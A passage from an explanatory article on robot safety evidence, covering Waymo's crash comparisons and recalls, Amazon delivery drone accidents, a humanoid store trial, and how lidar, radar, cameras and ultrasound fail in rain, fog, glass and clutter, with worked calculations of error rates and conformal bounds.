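| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1 | 9.5 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 10.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 1.9 |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 56% of the expected crashes, so the headline figure depends heavily on how Waymo compares with drivers there. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for each of the three cities without a serious crash, but the evidence is much stronger in some than in others. If its cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of no serious crash would have been 15% in Atlanta, 3% in Austin and about 1 in 24,000 in Los Angeles.

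When Waymo cannot get a police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" and leaves it out of the serious category. If five of these crashes later proved serious, the reduction would fall slightly, from 95% to 86%.

The figure for all injuries is based on more events, about 183 observed against 1,024 expected. The statistical interval for the reduction is narrow, from 79% to 85%. The larger uncertainty is how many injury crashes human drivers fail to report. Without any adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

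Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the front-to-rear total includes crashes in which another car hit a Waymo from behind, which better driving by the Waymo can only partly prevent. For intersection crashes, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, found a 96% reduction after 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. After almost five times that distance, the reduction is still 96%, and the same Poisson method gives a narrower interval of 94% to 98%.

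### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison does not cover freeways or snow. It also omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its behaviour may have contributed, and crashes while it was legally parked. Police databases omit such vehicles too, so the comparison stays fair, but a team that wanted to know all the harm a robot caused would have to count these crashes too.

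The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Comparing Waymo with it shows whether Waymo has fewer crashes than the traffic around it, but not whether it drives as well as a sober, attentive person in a new car. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. A benchmark of sober drivers is much harder to build because nobody has a good estimate of how many miles people drive drunk.

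Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. The result is an average over several years of releases. The company doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because it hasn't yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

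These statistics also measure only safety. When a Waymo car encounters something unusual, it can request more information from a remote worker. If the car blocks a lane while it waits and cannot continue without help, it has failed under the definition used here, but it appears in the crash statistics only if someone hits it.

### Failures that barely change the crash rate

Waymo has recalled its cars several times for mistakes that caused few or no injuries. Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, a recall means reporting a defect to NHTSA and then changing the software or restricting where the cars drive. In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars after minor crashes with gates, chains and other obstacles in the road, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

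The next recall, in December 2025, involved stopped school buses, which US drivers must not pass while the red lights flash. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. Cars running this software sometimes stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in the way, and drove on while the lights were still flashing. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this before, so the miles driven with older software gave no warning.

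Waymo's own monitoring found the first case on 22 September, and the company updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations by then, and no car had hit anyone. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

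NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on the flood recall of May 2026, describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating conditions, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. These restrictions reduced service in bad weather, but they protected all 3,791 cars within hours, while a permanent remedy was still in development.

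Failures in freeway construction zones have been harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into these zones by Waymo cars in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs that closed a ramp. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane, because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

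The problem came back, with eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 11 November California barred Waymo from its freeways. The state cited three cars that had entered a closed section of Highway 101 and one that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 events involved no collisions or injuries, but it suspended freeway trips in its other markets as well. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, and at the end of November it was still working on a remedy.

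Waymo filed a recall at the same time after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, as Claims Journal also reports.

None of this contradicts the 95% figure. Crashes per mile mainly measure how well a car handles common situations, such as intersections. Suppose the fleet met a flooded high-speed road once every 50 million miles and drove into the water every time. That would have happened about five times in 271 million miles, too few to change the injury rate much. For rare conditions, the number of encounters, such as with stopped school buses or closed lanes, is a better measure of exposure than miles. The recall reports give the number of failures but not the number of encounters, so nobody can calculate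 from them how often the cars behaved correctly.

The 13 construction-zone entries also happened on only three dates, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software that meet the same cones are likely to make the same mistake, but the Poisson formula assumes that failures are independent. The upper limit of the resulting interval is about three times the lower limit if the entries are counted as 13 independent events, and about 14 times if they are counted as three. An operator that adds robots therefore gains less evidence about rare failures than the extra miles suggest, and one bad update can affect the whole fleet at once.

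Better sensors alone would not have prevented several of these failures. The car detected the flood, and the cars at the school buses had already begun to stop. In both cases the software responded wrongly to something it had detected. When engineers sort failures by cause, they should record whether the robot missed the hazard or detected it and responded wrongly, because the two problems need different fixes.

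### Amazon's delivery drones

Amazon's MK30 is a six-rotor drone that takes off vertically, cruises like an aeroplane at about 67 mph and drops packages from a height of about 13 feet. Most of the public information about it concerns crashes.

On 16 December 2024, two MK30 drones were flying in light rain at Amazon's test range in Oregon. As the first came in to land, it cut power to its motors at 217 feet and fell. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) describes the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Faulty height readings from the lidar led the software to register that the drones had landed. A software update had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain.

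The previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two metal switches underneath that closed when the drone touched the ground. According to a person familiar with the design, its software confirmed a landing only when two of the three sensors agreed, so a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the motors. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30.

Amazon called the account misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the old arrangement would have prevented the accident. It also said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models. After the crashes, it changed the software to use several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident, but it declined to explain how. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the changes on 12 March 2025. The fix suggests that the two drones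 relied too heavily on a single measurement, though Amazon may be right that nobody can prove what the switches would have done. A second measurement helps only if rain doesn't disturb it in the same way, and outsiders cannot check this without knowing what the inputs are.

The October 2025 collisions in Tolleson, Arizona, had a different cause. Amazon's ground crews normally checked the surroundings from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* gives times that show why this was not enough:

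| Time on 1 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Crews scan the area and find nothing in the way |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise a mobile crane |
| 09:49 | A drone hits the crane's boom |
| Shortly afterwards | A second drone hits the same crane, which is standing still |

The crane reached about 197 feet above the ground, and the planned route was at about 200 feet. According to its recorded track, the first drone stayed at that height and did not change heading before the data stopped about 150 feet from the crane, roughly a second and a half away at cruising speed. The crane operator put the impacts lower, at 150 to 165 feet. The first drone's battery came loose and caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

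The crews' morning scan was accurate at the time but out of date an hour later. With scans only in the morning and at midday, a crane raised just after the first can stand unnoticed for about five hours. Engineers could scan more often, collect notices of planned crane work, fly the drones higher, or give them sensors that reliably detect a thin boom in time to turn. The second collision was easier to prevent. Halting other flights on a route as soon as a drone on it disappears might have saved the second aircraft, depending on how quickly Amazon's system detected the loss.

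Amazon delivery drones have hit cables at least twice. An MK30 struck one in Waco, Texas, in November 2025. On 20 November 2026, another drone hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. It lost a propeller, came down on the roof of a garage or shed and became tangled in power lines, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, an entry in an incident registry. The electricity company briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove the drone. Amazon said there were no injuries. Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, reports that the FAA opened an investigation. The NTSB was also gathering information. The next section explains why sensors have difficulty with rain, booms and cables.

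In about 14 months of delivery service, four drones hit a crane or a cable in at least three separate events. This count excludes the two test crashes in Oregon, because Amazon says it uses closed test sites to push the aircraft to its limits. Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of flights, which the accident findings do not give. If Amazon made 100,000 flights in that time, three events would mean one per 33,000 flights, with an interval from one per 11,000 to one per 160,000. With a million flights, the rate and both ends of the interval would be ten times lower. The public can learn how an operator's drones fail from accident findings, but cannot work out the failure rate until the operator publishes its flights alongside its crashes.

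### Robots with arms

Even less public data is available for robots with arms. On 2 and 3 November 2026 the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT ran six of its G2 humanoids for 24 hours in a working convenience store in Shanghai and broadcast the trial live. The robots stocked shelves, made coffee, served hot food, greeted customers and cleared rubbish. Some participants tried to make the work harder by putting obstacles in the robots' way or shaking a container while a robot tried to pick food from it. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports 1,730 completed tasks, including 683 greetings, 369 items fetched or delivered and 147 coffees.

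Four of the six robots passed AGIBOT's assessment. The robot that patrolled the shelves did not restock them fast enough. The cleaning robot found a full rubbish bin during the night, left its planned route and ended up outside the store. To AGIBOT's credit, these failures became public. The second is an example of a rare event involving an ordinary object, since a full bin can leave a cleaning robot with a task it cannot finish and no suitable fallback.

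The task count is weak evidence of reliability. Greetings make up 39% of it, and a failed greeting does no harm. The robots completed 1,047 other tasks in 144 robot-hours, or about seven an hour each. Calculating how often they succeeded or needed help would require the number of attempts and the number of times a person stepped in. TechSpot notes that the report on the trial doesn't mention whether the robots needed human help, maintenance or charging breaks. Łysoń (2026), in *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, an article in the Polish magazine CHIP, likewise asks how much of the work the robots did by themselves.

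Even a complete record of one day would leave the rate of serious failures very uncertain. If the cleaning robot's departure was the only serious failure in 144 robot-hours, the 95% interval runs from one every 26 hours to one every 5,700 hours. A store owner would have to station someone beside the robots at the first rate but could leave them alone for months at the second.

Robots in paid service should have better records, but their operators rarely publish them. Agility Robotics, a US company, rents out humanoids that work in warehouses and factories. In the talk *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, two of its engineers, Bogle and Corpuz (2026), describe its approach to reliability but give no figures for uptime, interventions or failures. They recommend setting a target for availability, detecting faults sooner and shortening repairs, and they put short repairs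 ahead of preventing failures.

Arithmetic supports this advice for availability. If a robot works for an average of m hours between failures and each repair takes r hours, its availability is m/(m + r). A robot that fails every 20 hours and takes an hour to repair is available 95.2% of the time. Cutting the repair to ten minutes raises this to 99.2%. To match that with one-hour repairs, the robot would have to run six times as long between failures, or 120 hours, which is usually much harder to achieve. The advice applies only to the help target, not the harm target, because a fast repair doesn't help a person the robot has already hit.

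Bogle and Corpuz also report that their robots depend on unreliable Wi-Fi and on a cloud service that assigns the work, a source of failure that a trial in one shop could easily miss. A moving robot loses its connection more often than a fixed machine does, and may receive the same command twice when it reconnects. The engineers therefore want commands that have the same effect however often they arrive, such as "put the box on shelf 4" rather than "move forward one metre". A fault in the cloud service can also stop many robots at once, much as one software release affected all of Waymo's cars.

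The most informative record so far for a cart without arms is the university trial by Macenski and colleagues, who published its hours, miles, recoveries and the main causes of those recoveries. A buyer could ask a supplier for the same figures from its existing customers, along with the floors, speeds and software versions involved. The supplier may have good commercial reasons to refuse, but the buyer would then have to run a trial to get this information.

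### What shared failure reports would add

Each robot operator sees only its own failures. Suppose a warehouse company runs 50 carts for 4,000 hours each per year, or 200,000 hours in total. The table shows what the company could learn from one year of data if other companies with similar carts shared theirs.

| Companies sharing data | Hours per year | Collision rate ruled out by a year with none | How often a fault of one per million hours appears |
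|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | Above 15 per million hours | Every 5 years |
| 5 | 1 million | Above 3 per million hours | Every year |
| 20 | 4 million | Above 0.75 per million hours | Every 3 months |

Only the group of 20 could check within a year whether the cart meets its target of less than one collision with a person per million hours. The last column probably matters more. A company working alone may run its carts for years before a rare fault appears, and then learn of it from an injury. With shared reports, it could fix the fault after another company's near miss. These gains depend on the carts and sites being alike, and they shrink if all the companies use the same navigation software, for the reason Waymo's grouped failures illustrate.

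Waymo's comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers is credible because crash reports are compulsory in the United States. The reports do not include mileage, however. Kusano and colleagues took it from Waymo's public website, so their study depended on figures that the company chose to publish. Comparing driverless cars with human drivers in the same district also requires the zip code of each crash. NHTSA removed the zip code field from its crash form in June 2025 and restored it that September, and Waymo's data file has no zip codes for crashes in between.

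Crash reports alone would also have missed most of the failures behind the recalls. The cars that passed school buses or drove in closed freeway lanes hit nobody. Waymo's monitoring, police citations and a driver's video revealed some of these events. A useful reporting scheme for carts, drones and humanoids would therefore cover near misses and calls for help as well as collisions. Each report would state the software version, the conditions, what the robot should have done and what it did. Operators would also publish their total hours, flights or tasks.

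Companies have understandable reasons to resist reporting failures. Reports can reveal customers and trade secrets, and an operator that looks hardest for failures may appear to have the worst robots. In 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo reported to NHTSA, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and such contacts usually leave only dents and scratches. A cart maker that reported every such scrape would look worse than one that reported only injuries. Common definitions of severity would remove much of this disadvantage, and the reports could go to a neutral body that publishes causes and totals without naming the customer. Investigators already release enough detail for others to learn from a single case. For example, a drone operator can use the times from Tolleson to consider how long a new crane could stand on the operator's own routes before someone noticed.

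## Detecting obstacles in rain, dust, darkness and clutter

A sensor can detect an obstacle only if enough light, sound or radio energy travels from the obstacle to the sensor. A cable or a pane of glass may return too little, and rain or dust can produce echoes where there is no obstacle. Software can often detect an obstacle from a weak signal, but not when no signal reaches the sensor.

### How sensors measure distance

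A single camera records direction and brightness, but not distance. A stereo camera adds distance by comparing images from two lenses side by side, because a near object shifts more between the images than a far one. If the focal length is f pixels and the lenses are B metres apart, an object that shifts by s pixels is at distance

Z = f·B/s

An error of e pixels in measuring the shift between the two images causes a distance error of about Z²·e/(f·B), where Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels and B is the spacing between the lenses. The error therefore grows with the square of the distance. With a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 10 cm apart, a half-pixel error shifts the measured distance by about 3 cm at 2 m and 70 cm at 10 m. The software also has to find the same detail in both images. Blank walls have no detail to match, and darkness and glare hide detail. A 5 mm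 cable 10 m away covers only about a third of a pixel.

Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. An echo from 10 m away returns 67 nanoseconds after the pulse leaves. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but it can miss some materials. Clear glass lets most of a pulse through, a mirror or still water reflects most of it away from the sensor, and black cloth absorbs most of it. Lidar can also miss thin objects between its beams. Beams half a degree apart vertically are 9 cm apart at 10 m, and a horizontal cable can fit between them.

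Most vehicle radars send out radio waves about 4 mm long with a steadily changing frequency. The transmitted frequency has changed by the time an echo returns, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. Fog droplets are far smaller than the wavelength and barely affect the waves. However, radar measures direction coarsely, and echoes that bounce off several surfaces can cause it to detect obstacles that don't exist.

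An ultrasonic sensor measures distance by timing an echo, which takes about 17 milliseconds to return from an object 3 m away. It works on glass and in the dark, but only at short range, and thin or soft objects reflect little sound. A touch sensor works on almost anything solid, but the robot has to move slowly enough for the contact to be harmless. *GlassGuard*, discussed below, cites drones that touch suspected glass to confirm it is there.

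| Obstacle | Why sensors miss it | What may still detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Glass, mirrors | Light passes through or bounces away | Ultrasound, touch, a camera that finds the frame |
| Cables | Too thin for pixels and gaps between beams | Radar, if the cable is roughly side-on |
| Black or wet surfaces | Too little laser light returns | Radar, ultrasound |
| Overhanging objects | A flat laser scan passes underneath | 3D lidar, a depth camera |
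| Drop-offs | The near edge hides the bottom | A depth sensor pointing down at the edge |

Drop-offs are hard to detect from a distance because the near edge hides most of the hole. A sensor 1 m above the floor and 5 m from a ditch half a metre wide can see only 10 cm down the far wall, so it can't tell whether the ditch is 10 cm deep or 2 m. Beams that enter a deep hole return nothing, but neither do beams that hit some black floors. A robot whose software treats unobserved space as free, as Nav2 does by default, could drive into the hole.

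Water causes a similar problem, because lidar and cameras may detect the surface without measuring the depth. A robot with an accurate map of the dry ground can compare heights. If the water's edge is 30 cm above the lowest point of the road, the water there is 30 cm deep. Without such a map, the robot should assume that the water is too deep. (Waymo's flood recall concerned a car that detected the water and drove in anyway.)

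### How fast a drone can approach a cable

Suppose a drone detects a cable at distance d, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a m/s². Solving the stopping formula for speed gives the fastest safe approach:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With d = 10 m, t = 0.2 s and a = 5 m/s², this is √101 − 1, or about 9 m/s. A better planner cannot raise the limit for stopping, because nothing triggers it to slow the drone before the cable is detected. Halving the reaction time raises the limit only to 9.5 m/s, while doubling the detection distance raises it to 13 m/s. At 30 m/s, roughly the cruising speed of Amazon's MK30, the same drone would have to detect the cable 96 m away.

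Swerving can help. If climbing 1 m is enough to clear the cable, the manoeuvre takes 0.63 s at 5 m/s², plus the reaction time, so the drone could approach at 12 m/s. But it would first have to check that the space above was clear, and power lines usually come in groups.

In *Omnidirectional Solid-State mmWave Radar Perception for UAV Power Line Collision Avoidance*, Malleo and Ebeido (2026) fitted six small radars to a drone and flew it toward a disused power line with wires 10 and 20 mm thick. The long-range front radar typically detected the wires from just over 10 m, and the drone avoided them at up to about 10 m/s. The other radars detected them from about 7 m, which allowed 5 m/s. The drone also avoided a steel wire only 1.2 mm thick. When a radar pointed within about 30 degrees of square-on to a wire, it measured the wire's nearest point, the one the drone most needs to avoid.

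Malleo and Ebeido's formula for emergency braking uses a safety margin instead of the reaction distance. The margin has to cover every delay, including a wait of up to 0.1 s for the next radar measurement, which is up to 1 m of flight at 10 m/s. Their flights show that radar can detect wires at useful distances, but not how often it misses one.

Other sensors can detect thin obstacles too. The palm-sized drone in *Saranga* (2026) used ultrasound and succeeded in 17 of 21 trials among poles and boards as little as 1.5 cm thick. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from 58% to 95%. *Skyshield* (2025) used an event camera, whose pixels report changes in brightness instead of full images, to detect steel wire 0.86 mm thick and kite string 0.33 mm thick. Its method located them more accurately than two traditional line detectors, but a drone also needs to measure how far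 away the wire or string is.

### Measurements in rain, fog and snow

*Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent weather test. From January 2022 to March 2024, radars, lidars and cameras outdoors recorded fixed targets up to 250 m away while instruments across the site measured the weather. In rain of more than 100 mm/h, mixed with some hail, the radar echo from a target 175 m away fell by 20 decibels, to 1% of its normal power. Across that day's rain, the echo weakened by about 0.16 decibels for each extra millimetre per hour.

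Radar on a slow robot should lose much less of its signal, because it only needs to work over short distances. If all the loss came from rain in the air, the echo from a target 20 m away would weaken by 2.3 decibels, or about 40%. But water on the sensor's cover weakens the echo by the same proportion at any distance. Smith and colleagues found that such wetting had a large effect. One radar echo kept weakening through a foggy morning although the visibility stayed the same, which they attribute to droplets collecting on the sensor and the target. During rain of less than 7 mm/h, drops on the camera's window at times blurred the image more than the earlier downpour had. All three types of sensor took time to recover after heavy rain.

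These results make it hard to set weather limits on when a robot may operate. Even with five instruments measuring raindrops on one site, the rain rate was uncertain by up to about 20 mm/h, so a rule such as "stop above 30 mm/h" would need a large margin. Smith and colleagues suggest that vehicles might instead use their own sensor data to judge how well the sensors are working.

*Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) measures fog density using lidar echoes from fog close to the sensor, which most software discards as noise. In uniform fog of density β, the strength of an echo from distance r is proportional to e^(−2βr), where the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. A plot of the logarithm of echo strength against distance is therefore a straight line with a slope of −2β. The estimated range is 3.912/β, the distance at which contrast falls to 5%.

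Two recordings in heavy fog on a test track gave fog densities of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, or a range of 17 to 19 m. At that density, only about 1.5% of the light survives the round trip to an object 10 m away. A regression based on these fog measurements predicted the distance at which the lidar first detected an object, with an average error of 2 m over six runs. A warehouse cart at 2 m/s could easily stop within 15 m, even on the wet floor from the earlier example, but a car at 40 mph needs about 23 m for braking alone at 7 m/s². For the cart, false obstacles are probably the greater problem, because the lidar records a nearby point wherever the fog's echo is stronger than the object's.

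Range also depends heavily on the target. Kim, Park and Kim (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, drove past 60 cm panels of five materials in artificial rain and fog. In rain of 30 to 40 mm/h and in fog with 50 m visibility, reflective road-sign film still returned at least 74% of its clear-weather lidar points. Aluminium and steel panels disappeared at distances of 20 to 30 m. Chen (2026), in *How to choose the right perception for mobile robots*, advises buyers to use the detection range for the relevant target and lighting, not the advertised maximum. Chen works for a sensor maker, but the advice is sound. For the cart, that target might be a person in dark, wet overalls.

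Dirt on a lidar sensor can reduce its performance more than mist or dust in the air. *AVD* (2026) reports that, across 2,025 close-range scans for a robotic wheelchair, performance fell to 96% of the clear-air baseline in mist, 93% in dust, and 77% with a thin film over the sensor's opening.

Weather tests can mislead in two other ways. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, ran five lidar-based car detectors on two sets of winter recordings and found that accuracy improved as snowfall increased. Digitally removing the falling snow raised accuracy by an average of 6.7% in the snowier set, so the snowflakes did reduce accuracy. But the cars in the heavier snow also returned more lidar points, perhaps because settled snow made them larger and less mirror-like. A fair test has to compare similar objects at similar distances. Artificial rain also needs to be checked. *From Nominal Intensity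 to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports that rain set to 50 mm/h at one outdoor test site measured only about 31 mm/h.

### Glass, and the cost of false obstacles

*GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines a camera with lidar to map glass walls and doors. A neural network finds glass in the image, and the lidar measures the frames and edges around it. The software fits a flat pane between these frames and edges, checks the pane's angle against the image, and removes panes that are inconsistent with later views.

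Researchers drove a robot 2.1 km through nine scenes and compared its map with glass marked by hand. With a panoramic camera, the system had mapped 48% of the glass by the time the robot was 10 m away, 71% by 5 m, and eventually 85%. The current map covered an average of 89% of the glass within 2 m of the robot, so a robot relying on this map alone could still drive into a pane.

A competing method, MonoGlass3D, covered 98% of the glass within 2 m, but only by marking far more empty space as solid. Its map contained an average of 290 false blocks (cubes 1 m wide) at any moment, against 15 for GlassGuard. Guo and colleagues show examples in which false obstacles shortened the robot's planned path or removed it. Miss rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a detector, because a detector can lower it by marking more space as solid.

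### Adding a sensor or improving one

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors. Some systems merge the measurements before searching for objects, so two weak traces can together produce a detection. Others detect objects separately in each sensor's data and then compare the results. A robot that stops when either of two sensors reports an obstacle misses only the obstacles that both miss, but it also stops for false alarms from either one. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false stops, but the robot then misses any obstacle that either sensor misses.

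Suppose each of two sensors misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the robot stops for either. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in a million times. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that also defeats the other, such as mud thrown over both windows. This is a common-cause failure. The joint miss rate becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

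or about one in 20,000, which is 50 times worse. A third sensor behind the same mud would leave the rate at one in 20,000. Halving the shared misses, perhaps with a wiper or by mounting the sensors apart, would improve it to about one in 39,000.

A condition that affects both sensors can make them miss the same obstacle more often, even if it doesn't disable them completely. Suppose the sensors' windows are wet 1% of the time. Each sensor misses 10% of obstacles when wet, independently of the other, and none when dry. Each then misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same obstacle in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or one in 10,000. If their misses were unrelated overall, that rate would be one in a million.

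Results on K-Radar, a set of driving recordings in different weather, show how much accuracy a combination of sensors can lose in bad conditions. The scores below, from *RADE-Net* (2026), are average precision for detecting cars, out of 100. Missed cars and false detections both lower the score.

| Sensors (model) | Normal | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (Voxel-RCNN) | 81.8 | 46.9 | 37.2 |
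| Camera and lidar (VPFNet) | 81.2 | 44.9 | 36.9 |
| Radar (RTNH) | 49.9 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| Camera and radar (EchoFusion) | 51.5 | 14.2 | 40.2 |
| Camera and radar (DPFT) | 55.7 | 51.6 | 50.5 |

In heavy snow, the model with a camera and lidar did no better than the one with lidar alone. This is unsurprising because snow, rain or fog hid the whole camera image in 9 of the 58 recordings and part of it in another 28, according to *RAF* (2026). In sleet, one combination of camera and radar scored far below radar alone, while another scored above it. The models differ in more than their sensors, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each sensor, but it does show that a second sensor can make detection worse if the software keeps relying on it after it has stopped working. *RAF* addresses this by weighting each sensor according to its current reliability.

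Adding a sensor makes most sense when the obstacle returns no usable signal to the existing ones. For example, ultrasound can detect a pane of glass that lidar misses. But the extra hardware adds cost, and *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that such sensors often measure too few points, or too slowly, for navigation.

If the signal is there but hard to separate from noise, improving the existing sensor may be cheaper. On a dusty construction site, a lidar that keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse may record the dust cloud. In *Autoware in Construction* (2026), keeping the last echo and discarding the faintest points removed much of the dust while leaving traffic cones and a mannequin visible. The filter needs testing on dark clothing, which also returns faint echoes. *Fog-FWL* (2026) records the entire returning signal, so software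 can look for a car's weak echo behind the stronger one from fog.

### When the robot is wrong about its own position

A robot can measure its distance to an obstacle it detects directly, even if it is lost, but it has to calculate where a mapped obstacle is from its own estimated position and heading. If the estimated heading is wrong by 1 degree, a mapped wall 20 m away appears 35 cm to one side of its true position. This error matters most for glass walls, stairs and loading docks, which engineers often mark on the map because sensors detect them poorly.

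Smoke can disrupt obstacle detection and position tracking at the same time. *AF-RLIO* (2025) describes a wheeled robot that drove through artificial smoke outdoors. A standard method that tracks position with lidar and motion sensors failed immediately. Position errors among the methods compared ranged from 0.55 m to 12.8 m, and the method combining radar, lidar and motion sensors had the lowest. In the same smoke, a lidar-only robot would lose both its obstacle detection and its position on the map, which might have helped it avoid obstacles it couldn't detect.

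Radar can take over from lidar, but the robot has to detect when to switch. A drop in lidar points might mean smoke, or just that the robot has entered a large hall. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) therefore combines several signs, including the number, density and age of the lidar measurements, before switching from lidar to radar tracking. Satellite positioning has similar problems outdoors, because signals that bounce off buildings arrive late and shift the estimated position. A robot with several positioning methods can compare their results, but agreement is good evidence that the position is right only if the methods don't fail for the same reason.

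### How a perception system can report its uncertainty

A detector usually attaches a confidence to each result. It is well calibrated if 90% of its results with 90% confidence are correct. Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration in rare conditions. If a tenth of the test images show rain, a detector that is right 94% of the time in dry images and 54% in rain is right 90% of the time overall.

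Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs. *CovNav* (2026) lists two classical methods: training several networks separately, and running one network several times with random parts switched off. In both, engineers treat disagreement between the outputs as a warning. Neither method is guaranteed to catch every dangerous input. Networks with the same gap in their training data may all make the same mistake. A harmless input, such as a person in an unusual costume, may also trigger a warning, while a sheet of glass may not because it looks like an ordinary empty corridor.

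Conformal prediction sets an error bound from held-out data, meaning examples that engineers did not use for training. To put a bound on a distance estimate, they would:

1. Train the estimator and then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect n new examples with known true distances and record the size of each error.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 5%.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this error q.
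5. For each new estimate, report the estimate plus or minus q.

With 999 examples and α = 5%, k is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 0.4 m, the system reports a 6.0 m estimate as "5.6 to 6.4 m", and a cautious robot plans for 5.6 m.

The true distance is guaranteed to lie within the reported range with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any estimator, however poor, and any distribution of errors, provided the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the chance that it is no larger than the kth smallest held-out error is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

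This is a strong result, but it has three limitations. The miss rate is an average over all conditions, so the 5% of misses could all occur in rain. The bound also applies only to obstacles the system has detected, because there is no distance estimate for a cable it did not detect. Finally, small miss rates require a lot of data. For a finite bound, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 999 examples for a miss rate of one in 1,000 and 999,999 for one in a million.

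Distribution shift, a difference between calibration conditions and current ones, breaks the exchangeability assumption. If errors are normally distributed and rain doubles their typical size, a 95% bound set on dry days contains the true distance only 67% of the time. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a related effect in predictions of where pedestrians will walk. In unfamiliar scenes, coverage sometimes fell below the 90% target. This may be partly because the software also trimmed the predicted regions to keep the robot moving.

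Adaptive versions widen the bound after misses and narrow it after successes. This limits the long-run miss rate under stated conditions, as *CoCoNav* (2026) explains for its own method, but misses can still cluster, for example in the first minute of a storm. The robot also has to find out quickly whether it was right. It can do that for a pedestrian's next step, but it may learn of a missed cable only by hitting it. Robust versions widen the bound in advance to cover a chosen amount of shift. To choose that amount, a team has to estimate how different the new conditions might be, which is hard for conditions that nobody has recorded. Conformal bounds are useful for setting margins in known conditions, but a robot also needs a separate check that those conditions still apply.

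### Research on rare obstacles and shared misses

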